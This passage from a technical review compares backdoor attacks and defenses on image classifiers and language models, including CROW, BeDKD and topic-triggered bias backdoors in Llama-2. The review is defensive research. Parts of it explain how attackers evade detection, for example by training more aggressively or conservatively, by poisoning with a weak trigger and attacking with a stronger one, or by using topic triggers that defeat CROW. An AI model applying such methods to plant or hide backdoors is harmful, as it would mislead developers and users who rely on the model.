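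Removing a whole channel is also a restricted change, but a coarse one. If a channel serves both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, pruning can't remove one without the other, and ANP does no fine-tuning afterward to repair the loss. A soft mask, as in AWM, can weaken the weights that respond to the trigger and leave the rest of the channel alone. The difference should be largest in small networks, which have few channels to spare. Chai and Chen's results on a VGG with six convolutional layers are consistent with this. With 5,000 clean images, ANP reduced a BadNets model's accuracy from 85.98% to 77.34%, while AWM reduced it to 83.58%.

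The default bound τ on the trigger's L1 norm is 1,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. This bound excludes very few triggers. It allows an 18×18 patch at full contrast, and even replacing the whole picture with an unrelated image would be a change with an L1 norm of only about 1,024, if the values of both images are spread evenly and independently.

Chai and Chen found that accuracy falls as the bound τ grows, while ASR first drops quickly and then levels off or rises slightly. With ten images and no bound, AWM left the BadNets model with an accuracy of 66.03% and an ASR of 16.28%, both worse than with the bound. As with I-BAU, a search with too few constraints may be fitting the few images instead of finding the trigger.

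### Ten clean images

Chai and Chen's hardest test on CIFAR-10 gave each defense one image per class, with random flips and crops to add variety. These are the results for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, along with the defense effectiveness rate (DER) calculated from them:

| Defense | Accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.83% | 97.90% | 0.50 |
| ANP | 60.35% | 32.83% | 0.69 |
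| I-BAU | 60.18% | 97.33% | 0.36 |
| AWM | 76.46% | 8.98% | 0.89 |

AWM lowers ASR by 0.889 and accuracy by 0.114, so its DER is (0.889 − 0.114 + 1)/2 = 0.89. I-BAU scores below 0.50 because it loses 28 points of accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place. Even AWM's 11-point loss of accuracy is more than many users would accept.

Chai and Chen include images of the target class when they compute ASR, so a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%. By that standard, AWM removed the backdoor completely. The highest DER that any defense could reach in this test is about 0.94. AWM did about as well against four other attacks, with ASRs between 8.66% and 10.68%, though accuracy ranged from 69.94% to 78.26%.

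The accuracy figures are not reliable to two decimal places. The same paper also reports an accuracy of 53.26% for ANP, seven points lower, in what appears to be the same BadNets test. It gives two accuracies for AWM without the mask penalty, 80.38% and 66.32%. These differences could come from which ten images the defender happens to draw. They also make it hard to tell how much each part of AWM contributes, although adding soft masks to ANP lowered ASR for all five attacks, from an average of 36% to 12%.

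Reducing the clean set from 50 images to ten affects ANP more than AWM. With 50 images, both had an accuracy near 81% and an ASR near 11% on the BadNets model. Soft masks therefore make little difference for this attack until the clean set is extremely small. For three of the other four attacks, however, AWM was already about ten points more accurate than ANP with 50 images.

On GTSRB, where one image per class gives 43 images, AWM lowered accuracy by two to five points on ResNet-18 models with single-target attacks. On a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, with a Blended attack that spread noise over the whole image, it lowered accuracy by 21 points and reduced ASR from 99.78% to 2.10%.

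These results date from 2022. Logit-margin repulsion later reached a lower ASR with ten images, about 0.5%, but without the matching accuracy we cannot calculate a DER or say that the newer method is better overall. AWM's loss of 11 points is still a useful reference for any defense claimed to work with ten images.

### Do a few neurons carry the backdoor?

An experiment by Chai and Chen supports the idea that a backdoor can depend on a small part of the network. They applied AWM's mask to one layer at a time in the small VGG, using 100 clean images and an attack in which a small square trigger shifts every class to the next. (They name CIFAR-10 as the dataset, but the accuracies match their traffic-sign model.) Masking only the 32 filters of the first layer reduced ASR to 3.34%, compared with 5.38% when they masked all the layers. Masking any single later layer worked less well. For example,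 masking only the sixth layer, which has 128 filters, left ASR at 60.19%.

Iwahana and colleagues had less success with pruning. They used their defense's estimate of the trigger-activated change to prune neurons instead of fine-tuning the model. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR after pruning was 46.02%, and the ASR for the Trojan attack was 69.89%. Either the estimate missed important neurons, or the neurons left after pruning were enough to produce the target class.

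Fine-tuning the pruned models on clean images then brought some backdoors back:

| Model | ASR after pruning | ASR after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 37.74% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 69.89% | 97.86% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 32.61% | 0.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LIRA | 68.37% | 0.15% |

The GTSRB result is the clearest evidence that a backdoor can return during fine-tuning without new poisoned data. It probably returned because earlier layers still detected the trigger. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Tiny ImageNet, so backdoors do not always return. An evaluator should measure ASR again after any fine-tuning that follows pruning, even if ASR was close to zero before the fine-tuning.

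Finding the neurons with the highest TAC doesn't guarantee removal either. The neurons RNP pruned overlapped well with those neurons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but poorly on Tiny ImageNet, yet RNP left an average ASR of 62.65% on CIFAR-10 and only 11.24% on Tiny ImageNet. Iwahana and colleagues measured this overlap only in the last layer before classification, so RNP may have pruned backdoor neurons in earlier layers on Tiny ImageNet.

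The failures of the detector ABS at lower poisoning rates suggest that the rate may affect how concentrated a backdoor is. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder effect with the label-consistent attack, whose ASR after CLP was 2.84% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 5.96% at 5% and 10.04% at 1%. (Their table lists these rates in the opposite order, which contradicts their text and main results.) The other attacks show no steady trend.

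A strong trigger could spread the backdoor over more channels. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, a trigger δ changes the output of channel k by at most Cₖ · ‖δ‖. To change the output by 10, a trigger with an L2 norm of 5 needs a channel with a constant of at least 2, but a trigger with a norm of 20 needs only 0.5. Training on the stronger trigger therefore doesn't have to produce an unusually sensitive channel, and many ordinary channels can share the response. If they do, CLP should get worse as the trigger's L2 norm grows, even though it never searches for a trigger. A faint trigger needs more amplification, which is more likely to leave a visible outlier, although the network can also spread the amplification over several layers.

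None of these experiments varies the strength of a trigger, so the prediction is untested. They do suggest that covering the whole image with a trigger is not enough to spread a backdoor so widely that CLP can't remove it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Blended was the easiest attack to choose u for, and any value from 3 to 5 worked. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, Blended and BadNets had similar ASRs after CLP on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB. But at the usual blend ratio of 0.2, a Blended trigger has about the same L2 norm as a small patch, so it is not strong by this measure.

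An evaluator, who knows the trigger, can test the prediction by training models at several blending ratios, computing the TAC of every channel, and removing channels in descending order of TAC until ASR falls below 10%. If strong triggers spread the backdoor across more channels, the number of channels to remove will rise with the blending ratio.

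## Applying the same tests to language models

A trigger in text can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure, a writing style or a topic. The norms used for images measure changes in pixel values, so they don't apply to these triggers. Text classifiers such as BERT, with roughly 110 to 340 million parameters, assign a label, so the attack success rate (ASR) means the same as it does for images. Large language models, which researchers have mostly tested at 7 or 13 billion parameters, write a response, so the evaluator must decide which responses count as a success for the attacker.

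### Measuring a text trigger

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, tested triggers of very different forms. One attack inserts rare strings such as "cf", and another inserts the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." Others rewrite the whole text, for example as poetry. A topic trigger inserts nothing, because any ordinary question about the topic activates the backdoor. Each available measure of strength covers only some of these cases:

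| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words or tokens inserted | A style trigger changes almost every word, and a topic trigger inserts none |
| Rarity | How seldom the trigger occurs in ordinary text | Common words in an unusual combination, and most topics |
| Distance in embedding space | How far the trigger moves the model's internal representation of the text | The result depends on the model and layer, and backdoor training changes it |
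| Poisoning rate | Share of training examples with the trigger | How much the trigger changes each example |
| Training intensity | How hard the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data | Anything about the trigger itself |

Trigger length is a poor guide to how hard a backdoor is to remove. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) planted one backdoor with the word "BadMagic" and another that combined this word with two short phrases. Each used 500 poisoned examples to make the model refuse requests. After their defense, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 19.63% with the single word and 2.38% with the longer trigger. For Llama-2-13B, the order reversed, with 2.50% for the single word and 25.00% for the longer trigger.

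Some defenses look for odd words, so a trigger's rarity affects how well they work. ONION, for example, deletes words to which a separate language model assigns low probability. When Wu, Peng and colleagues tested it on movie reviews (the SST2 dataset), it reduced the ASR of the rare strings from 100% to 49.32%, but the fluent sentence still had an ASR of 91.67%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, instead measure how often a trigger recurs in the training data. They prove that an upper limit on the backdoor's error falls as the share of examples containing the trigger rises. This share is almost the same as the poisoning rate when the trigger is a rare word, but it overstates how strongly a common word can act as a trigger, because most occurrences of a common word are in clean examples with ordinary labels.

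Embedding distance is the closest text equivalent of an image norm, but inserting a word shifts every later word, so a position-by-position comparison doesn't work. An evaluator can instead compare a single summary vector for the whole text with and without the trigger. Both vectors should be computed in a clean model of the same architecture, because in the backdoored model the distance would also include the backdoor's response to the trigger.

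### Clean data and scoring for generated text

For a generative model, a clean example is a prompt with an acceptable response. Many responses may be acceptable, so checking one takes more than comparing it with a correct label. For example, a slightly hostile answer about a company can look normal on its own and become suspicious only when many answers about the company are also hostile.

The number of examples is a poorer measure of the amount of clean data for language models than for image models, because a language model learns from every token. One hundred responses of 100 tokens each provide 10,000 predictions to learn from, though neighboring predictions are far from independent. A clean-data budget should therefore be reported in both examples and tokens.

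Topic triggers complicate the definition of clean data because a clean example can contain the trigger, such as a question about the targeted company paired with a fair answer. Training on that example works directly against the backdoor, much like training on a triggered image with its correct label. But 100 general instructions may not include any questions about that company, so the topics in the clean set could matter more than its size.

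Scoring is simple when the attacker wants a fixed string, such as a particular line of code, but bias is a matter of degree. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-nano to rate the negativity of each response from 0 to 10, then divided the rating by 10. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 before any attack, so a successful defense should bring the score back to about 0.13, not to zero. An average of 0.40 could mean that every response is mildly negative or that a minority are extremely negative. The rating prompt also covers only how negative the text is, not what it is negative about, so a response that condemns the topic's opponents could get a high score.

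A defense can also reduce ASR by making the model write nonsense whenever the trigger appears. For language models, the equivalent of robust accuracy would be the quality of responses to triggered prompts. The usual tests of usefulness don't measure this, because their prompts contain no deliberate trigger. These tests include MT-bench, where another model grades answers from 0 to 10, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

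### Detectors and training intensity

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, asked whether an attacker can evade detection just by changing how hard the model trains on the poisoned data. They used RoBERTa-base, a classifier with about 125 million parameters, on movie reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure. They planted each backdoor in three ways:

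| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reaches 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reaches 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case.

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, reconstruct the trigger by searching the embedding space for a string that makes the model assign clean texts to the target class. The third is a meta-classifier like MNTD, but it examines summary statistics of each layer's weights. Yan, Mo and colleagues trained it on 100 models, half of them backdoored. On 140 models from the TrojAI competition, trained with typical settings, the three detectors detected 69% to 81% of the backdoored models.

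Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The largest drop was on hate speech, where the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Conservative training worked better against PICCOLO, and aggressive training against the other two detectors. PICCOLO detected almost no moderately trained backdoors on movie reviews, although it had the highest detection rate on the TrojAI models.

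Yan, Mo and colleagues explain the failures by plotting the loss around the true trigger. After aggressive training, only text very close to the trigger activates the backdoor, so a gradient search gets little guidance until it is almost at the trigger. The TrojAI report's explanation of why searches succeed suggested this way to evade them, and here it required only more training. After conservative training, the search can reach the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, too high for the detector to recognize it. These values are hard to reconcile with the reported ASRs, because a two-class model that chooses the target label has a loss of at most 0.69 on that input. The explanation requires only that the first loss be higher than the second, which is plausible for a backdoor that the model has barely learned.

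The experiment is good evidence that a detection rate measured at default settings is a poor guide to detection when an attacker uses other settings. It doesn't show which setting matters, because conservative training changes both the poisoning rate and the learning rate, and aggressive training changes both the learning rate and the duration. The rates in these controlled tests also cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how many clean models a lower alarm threshold would flag.

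### BeDKD and the balance of clean and poisoned examples

BeDKD repairs a classifier when the defender has both a few clean examples and the poisoned training set. It first copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping its internal features close to the original's. The copy unlearns the ordinary task but mostly keeps the backdoor. BeDKD then runs both models on the training set and treats an example as poisoned if their predicted probabilities differ by less than 0.1 on average over the classes. Finally, it trains a second copy, alternating between steps toward the correct answers on clean examples and steps away from the original model's answers on the poisoned ones.

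Wu, Peng and colleagues varied the number of clean examples for BERT on movie reviews, with 32 poisoned examples throughout. Averaging their results over six attacks gives:

| Clean examples per class | Clean examples in total | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 87.6% | 0.9% |
| 160 | 320 | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| 320 | 640 | 90.5% | 1.8% |
| 640 | 1,280 | 90.7% | 3.4% |

More clean data improved accuracy but left more of the backdoor in place. For the poetry trigger, ASR rose from 1.94% with the smallest clean set to 10.09% with the largest. Wu, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of clean to poisoned examples, since the 32 poisoned examples have less influence when the clean set is larger. When they fixed the clean set at 320 examples per class and added poisoned examples, the repair converged faster.

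They call 320 clean and 32 poisoned examples the best setting. The 320 is per class, so the total is 640 clean examples on movie reviews and 1,280 on a four-class news dataset. Using half as many clean examples lowered average ASR slightly and accuracy by half a point, so the choice between the two settings is a matter of preference.

With 640 clean examples, BeDKD did much better than plain fine-tuning on 20% of the training data (about 13,500 reviews), which left an average ASR of 66.53%. But BeDKD also learned from poisoned examples, and it may identify these less reliably when the poisoning rate is low. For the poetry trigger, its filter missed 50% of poisoned reviews and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. If those rates held at a poisoning rate of 10%, about 7 of the 32 examples BeDKD treats as poisoned would be clean. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 24 would be clean, and BeDKD would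 train the model to give wrong answers on them. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%.

One result suggests that defenders can use substitutes when they lack clean data from the right source. On a dataset of offensive tweets, defending with clean examples from a different hate-speech dataset reduced average ASR to 1.02%, and defending with examples written by GPT-4o reduced it to 1.54%. Accuracy fell from 82.12% before the defense to 81.67% and 79.42%, respectively.

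### Removing a backdoor with 100 clean examples

CROW, the method of Min, Pham and colleagues, needs only the model and a few clean examples. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a vector called the hidden state. In a clean model, the vector changes little from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, the trigger causes larger jumps. CROW measures these jumps by

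L_cons = average over layers and tokens of 1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁)

where Hₗ is the hidden state after layer l. For each batch of clean text, it changes every value in the input embeddings by 0.1 in the direction that increases L_cons. It then updates the weights to minimize

(ordinary language-modeling loss on the clean text) + α · (L_cons on the changed embeddings)

Min, Pham and colleagues argue that keeping hidden states similar from one layer to the next stops a small change in the input from growing as it passes through the network. Their argument is not a proof, because a layer that changes every hidden state only slightly can still multiply the distance between two very similar inputs. Even if the argument holds, the method limits only amplification, and a strong trigger needs less amplification, as with CLP.

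They poisoned 500 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and used 100 clean examples from the same set for the repair. (A defender drawing 100 at random would get about one poisoned example on average.) Five of their attacks come from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks and defenses that Li, Huang and colleagues published in 2025 with more than 200 experiments. The table averages over those five attacks:

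| Model and planted behavior | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after CROW | MT-bench before | MT-bench after fine-tuning | MT-bench after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, biased sentiment | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2 7B, refusal | 84.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2 13B, biased sentiment | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
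| Llama-2 13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral 7B, biased sentiment | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

(The paper prints 92.09% for the 7B refusal average before defense, but its five results average 84.09%.)

CROW removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. The claim that it consistently brings ASR below 5% is too strong, since four of the 30 results are higher, up to 25.00%. Its effect on usefulness also looks better than it is, because on the sentiment tasks it was compared with backdoored models that had very low MT-bench scores. CROW improved on those scores but was 0.9 to 1.5 points below plain fine-tuning.

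A real defender would have trouble choosing the weight α. Min, Pham and colleagues set it to 5.5 for biased sentiment and inserted code but 11 for refusals, and a defender doesn't know which behavior the attacker planted. They also report that increasing α by 1 reduces the 19.63% result to below 3%, but nobody could discover this without the trigger. In a test on a 7B code model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Their main experiments all use 100 examples, so they don't show how well CROW would work with ten.

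*BEEAR* (2024) also searches in embedding space, using a minimax procedure like I-BAU's. It relies on the observation that triggers move the model's embeddings in a fairly uniform direction. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but must specify a small set of behaviors for the search to use. The method is therefore better suited to behaviors a defender can anticipate, such as harmful instructions or insecure code, than to a bias on a topic nobody thought to check.

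### High poisoning rates as a stress test

Most of these experiments poison only a small share of the data so that the attack goes unnoticed. Das and colleagues consider a malicious model builder, who can poison as much of the data as they like. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% to make it biased about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They used five attacks, repeated two of them on the 13B model, and tested two defenses on the backdoored models.

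The two defenses were CROW and CleanGen. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and compares its token probabilities with those of a trusted reference model during generation. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's output.

The table shows average negativity over the three topics for two of the attacks on the 7B model, both with the topic as the trigger. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) trains on biased responses written by GPT-4, and the other attack on ones from Llama-2 itself. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

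| Poisoning rate | VPI | VPI after CROW | VPI after CleanGen | Llama-2 responses | Llama-2 responses after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

A higher poisoning rate did not make VPI more negative, but it made the bias harder for CROW to remove. At 33% and above, the model was more negative after CROW than before. Testing only the undefended attack would have missed this effect. But a high poisoning rate alone did not defeat CROW. At 100%, VPI and the attack trained on Llama-2's own responses had similar scores before the defense, but CROW removed all of the second attack's bias and none of VPI's.

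Min, Pham and colleagues had reduced VPI's ASR to below 1% on every model. Their trigger was the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI", while Das and colleagues used the topic. A topic affects much more of the prompt than a fixed phrase, which could explain why CROW failed, but the scoring and the source of the training responses also differed. Results for attacks with the same name are therefore comparable only if the trigger is known to be the same.

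CROW also reduced the average MMLU score from the original model's 0.46 to between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the attack. Guessing among four answers would score 0.25, so the worst-affected models lost most of the knowledge that MMLU measures. Das and colleagues did not report CROW's effect on a model without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from the defense itself. At a poisoning rate of 100%, the training data contains no ordinary examples, so the model may have become more negative in general. Scores on unrelated topics would show whether the bias still depends on the trigger.

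The attempts to make the model more positive are a weak test of either defense. The original model was already so positive that the best attack only lowered its average negativity on a topic from 0.13 to 0.10.

CleanGen brought negativity close to the original level and kept MMLU between 0.44 and 0.48. But its reference model was the original Llama-2 from which Das and colleagues had made the backdoored versions. A defender who has that model could often use it instead. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has abilities that the trusted one lacks, but then it may replace some of the tokens the defender wanted to keep.

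## Comparing many attacks and defenses under common conditions

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a defense and compare it with a few others, with each paper using its own models and settings. Such results can disagree widely, as they did for CLP. Three larger projects ran many attacks and defenses on shared code, which removes some of the differences in setup.

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined how attacks depend on the trigger's size and transparency. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defense papers, then ran their own tests on datasets of very different difficulty.

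| | TrojanZoo (2022 version) | BackdoorBench | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Defenses tested | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, subsets of ImageNet and of a face dataset | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Networks | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 |
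| Poisoning rates compared | Not a main variable | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Scale | 10 models per setting | 11,492 attack-defense pairs | Over 3,000 experiments |

(Some passages in the review give 15 defenses, but its list has 16.)

Wu and colleagues count 11,492 attack-defense pairs from 12 attacks, 16 defenses, five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets. Testing every combination would give 15,360 pairs, so about a quarter are missing. Some of the missing pairs were probably impossible to test, because three of the pruning defenses need batch normalization, which ConvNeXt and ViT do not use.

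The survey by Abad and colleagues shows why common tests are useful. Over 73% of the defenses it covers had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defense, and about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run.

### Trigger size and transparency

Pang and colleagues describe a patch by its side length and its transparency, from 0 (opaque) to 1 (invisible). A transparency of 0.8 therefore means a blending ratio of 0.2 inside the patch. They kept the drop in clean accuracy from each attack below 3% and measured ASR on CIFAR-10 without a defense.

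At a transparency of 0.8, enlarging the patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%. The exception was an attack whose trigger imitates the reflection of another image; its ASR rose by over 30%. Transparency had a larger effect. With a 3×3 patch, the ASR of most attacks dropped sharply once transparency exceeded 0.6. Transparency hardly affected Latent Backdoor, which trains the model's internal features instead of its final predictions, or IMC, which optimizes the trigger and the model together.

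Pang and colleagues conclude that transparency matters more than trigger size, but they varied transparency over a wider range. Going from a 2×2 to a 5×5 patch multiplies the L2 norm by 2.5, while going from a transparency of 0.8 to an opaque patch multiplies it by 5. BadNets had an ASR of 72.4% with a 3×3 patch at a transparency of 0.8, and 94.5% in another test with an opaque one, a gain of about 10 percentage points per doubling of the norm. If going from 2×2 to 5×5 raised ASR by less than 10 points, the gain from size was less than 8 points per doubling, so for BadNets the two effects are closer when compared per doubling of the norm.

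The strength an attack needs also depends on the images. On ten ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels, BadNets reached an ASR of only 11.4% with a 7×7 patch at 0.8 transparency, about what a model without a backdoor would score if the test included target-class images. Of the seven attacks tested at this setting, only IMC worked, with an ASR of 96.6%. BadNets reached 90.0% with an opaque 3×3 patch, which is smaller but has more than twice the L2 norm.

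*TROJANZOO*, a 2020 preprint by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, also tests how trigger size affects two input filters. NEO, which covers parts of the image with a block and checks whether the prediction changes, detected more images with a 6×6 trigger than with a 3×3 one. STRIP was less sensitive to size. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected only 7% of images with an opaque BadNets trigger, but 91% with Latent Backdoor and 99% with IMC. Gao and colleagues had detected every triggered CIFAR-10 image at a stricter threshold, so STRIP's performance against a patch evidently depends on more than the type of attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that the Latent Backdoor and IMC triggers dominate the mixed images, which fits the earlier finding that STRIP works only if the trigger survives mixing.

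Larger triggers also helped an attacker who knew the defense. When Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to evade STRIP, STRIP's detection rate for triggered images fell by more than 85 percentage points with a 6×6 trigger. The adaptation worked less well with a 3×3 trigger, probably because a smaller trigger gives the optimizer less to adjust. A test with fixed attacks could therefore show that larger triggers favor the defender, while an adaptive test shows the opposite.

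In BackdoorBench, networks clearly fit poisoned examples faster when the Blended or SIG trigger was stronger. With a stronger Blended trigger, they were also less likely to forget those examples. BadNets was an exception, because its poisoned examples sometimes took longer to learn than clean ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the small patch does not survive the random changes made to images during training. At the usual settings, a BadNets patch and a Blended trigger have similar L2 norms, so the L2 norm alone does not predict how visible a trigger will be in the training loss.

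### Different trigger strengths in training and testing

Wu and colleagues paired training and test triggers of different strengths on CIFAR-10 with two networks. They used five Blended ratios, from 0.01 to 0.4, and five SIG amplitudes, from 5 to 40. A Blended ratio of 0.01 changes a pixel by at most two or three of its 255 brightness levels.

Once the training trigger was strong enough for the model to learn, a stronger test trigger generally produced a higher ASR. For Blended at a 5% poisoning rate, the model needed a blending ratio above 0.05 to learn the trigger. Models that learned from a weak trigger also responded well to stronger ones, but models trained on a strong trigger often failed to respond to weaker ones. In those models, a weak trigger activated few of the neurons involved in the backdoor, and its effect faded in later layers. Higher poisoning rates made the backdoor respond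 to a wider range of triggers.

These results agree with those for the noise pattern in the Blended attack paper, and they make it fairly clear that an attacker does best by poisoning with the weakest trigger the model can learn and using a stronger one at test time. The tests of these combinations included no defenses, so they don't show whether a repaired model still responds to a stronger trigger.

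A trigger's position can also affect whether it activates a backdoor. When a model was trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger in one top corner, a trigger in the other top corner could activate the backdoor, but one in a bottom corner could not. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, so an evaluator should not assume that a moved patch is a weaker version of the same trigger.

### How the poisoning rate changes the result

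Without a defense, ASR usually rises with the poisoning rate. BackdoorBench shows that this does not always hold after a defense. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found two main patterns.

ASR mostly rose steadily with the amount of poisoned data when the defense filtered out suspicious training examples, as Spectral Signatures does. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned images misses two or three out of 50, but 250 out of 5,000, which is more than enough for many backdoor attacks to work. Part of the rise would happen even without the filter, because the attack improves with more poisoned data.

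CLP showed the same pattern, although it uses no data. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning spreads the backdoor across more neurons, which makes it harder to prune them all without losing accuracy. This fits the weakness in CLP's cutoff, which can miss every backdoor channel in a layer if there are several. But Zheng and colleagues found that ASR for the label-consistent attack (LC) fell as the poisoning rate increased, so the pattern may not hold for every attack.

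As the poisoning rate increased, ASR after plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. At very low rates, the model has barely learned the backdoor. At intermediate rates, the backdoor works well, but the model fits the clean images so closely that fine-tuning on them changes the weights very little. At high rates, the model fits the clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes the weights more. For LC, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%.

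LC is an unusual example, though, because it poisons only images of the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. If the rate is a share of the whole training set, the model at 10% has seen no unaltered image of that class. Failing on most clean images of that class would be enough to lower accuracy from 99% to 92%. The sharp change between 5% and 10% may therefore be weak evidence about attacks that relabel images from other classes. For those attacks, the explanation of Min, Qin and colleagues is more convincing: heavy poisoning gives triggered images features of their own, which fine-tuning can disconnect from the target class.

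Under either explanation, a fine-tuning defense tested only at 10% poisoning may look much better than it would at 1%. ANP and I-BAU did relatively well at all five rates, with a few exceptions.

Defenses respond differently in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results. The table gives ASR averaged over attacks and networks, and the range of clean accuracy over the four rates. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces.

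| Defense | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 9–13% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 47–58% |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 56–63% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 38–40% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 48–55% |

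Meta-Sift and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned images that differ from a clean majority. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so an attack that relabels 1% of the training set adds 500 poisoned images to the target class, and half the class is then poisoned. At 5%, about five in six images with the target label are poisoned, and at 20%, about 19 in 20, so the clean images become the outliers. A 5% poisoning rate is therefore a much harsher test of these methods on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, where a third of the target class would be poisoned.

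The defenses with low ASRs also greatly reduced accuracy. Without an attack or a defense, the four networks averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100. Meta-Sift reduced this to 12.6% and I-BAU to 39.6%, even with no poisoned data. Meta-Sift's ASR of 8.3% therefore comes from a model too inaccurate to be useful, perhaps because it trained on too few selected images. I-BAU's steady ASR is more useful evidence, but losing half of the accuracy is a serious drawback.

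NAD's improvement between the 1% and 5% poisoning rates is partly due to averaging over different attacks. Narcissus, which leaves the labels unchanged, can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100, the size of the target class, so the averages at higher rates exclude it. Its average ASR without a defense was about 69%. If NAD had no effect on Narcissus and the other four attacks averaged 20.5% at both rates, the overall average would still fall from about 30% to 20.5% when Narcissus was excluded. Comparisons between rates should include only the attacks tested at all of them.

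### Settings

Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defense, testing against BadNets and Blended at a 5% poisoning rate. The choice mattered most for the pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP, where it strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. With NAD, imitating the teacher too closely severely reduced accuracy, while imitating it too loosely left the Blended backdoor in place. The setting they varied for I-BAU made little difference.

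Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defense's official code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably understates what several defenses can do. This matters more for accuracy than for ASR. Even a defender with only 50 labeled images would notice that I-BAU had reduced accuracy from 80% to 40% and could try gentler settings, but would not see whether the backdoor was still in place. For ASR, the default settings may therefore be close to what a defender would use in practice, unless the defender plants a known backdoor and uses it for tuning.

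### Larger datasets

On ImageNet-1K, most defenses either left the backdoor working or made the model much less accurate. The table shows the range of averages that Abad and colleagues reported at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Without an attack or a defense, average accuracy was about 69%.

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
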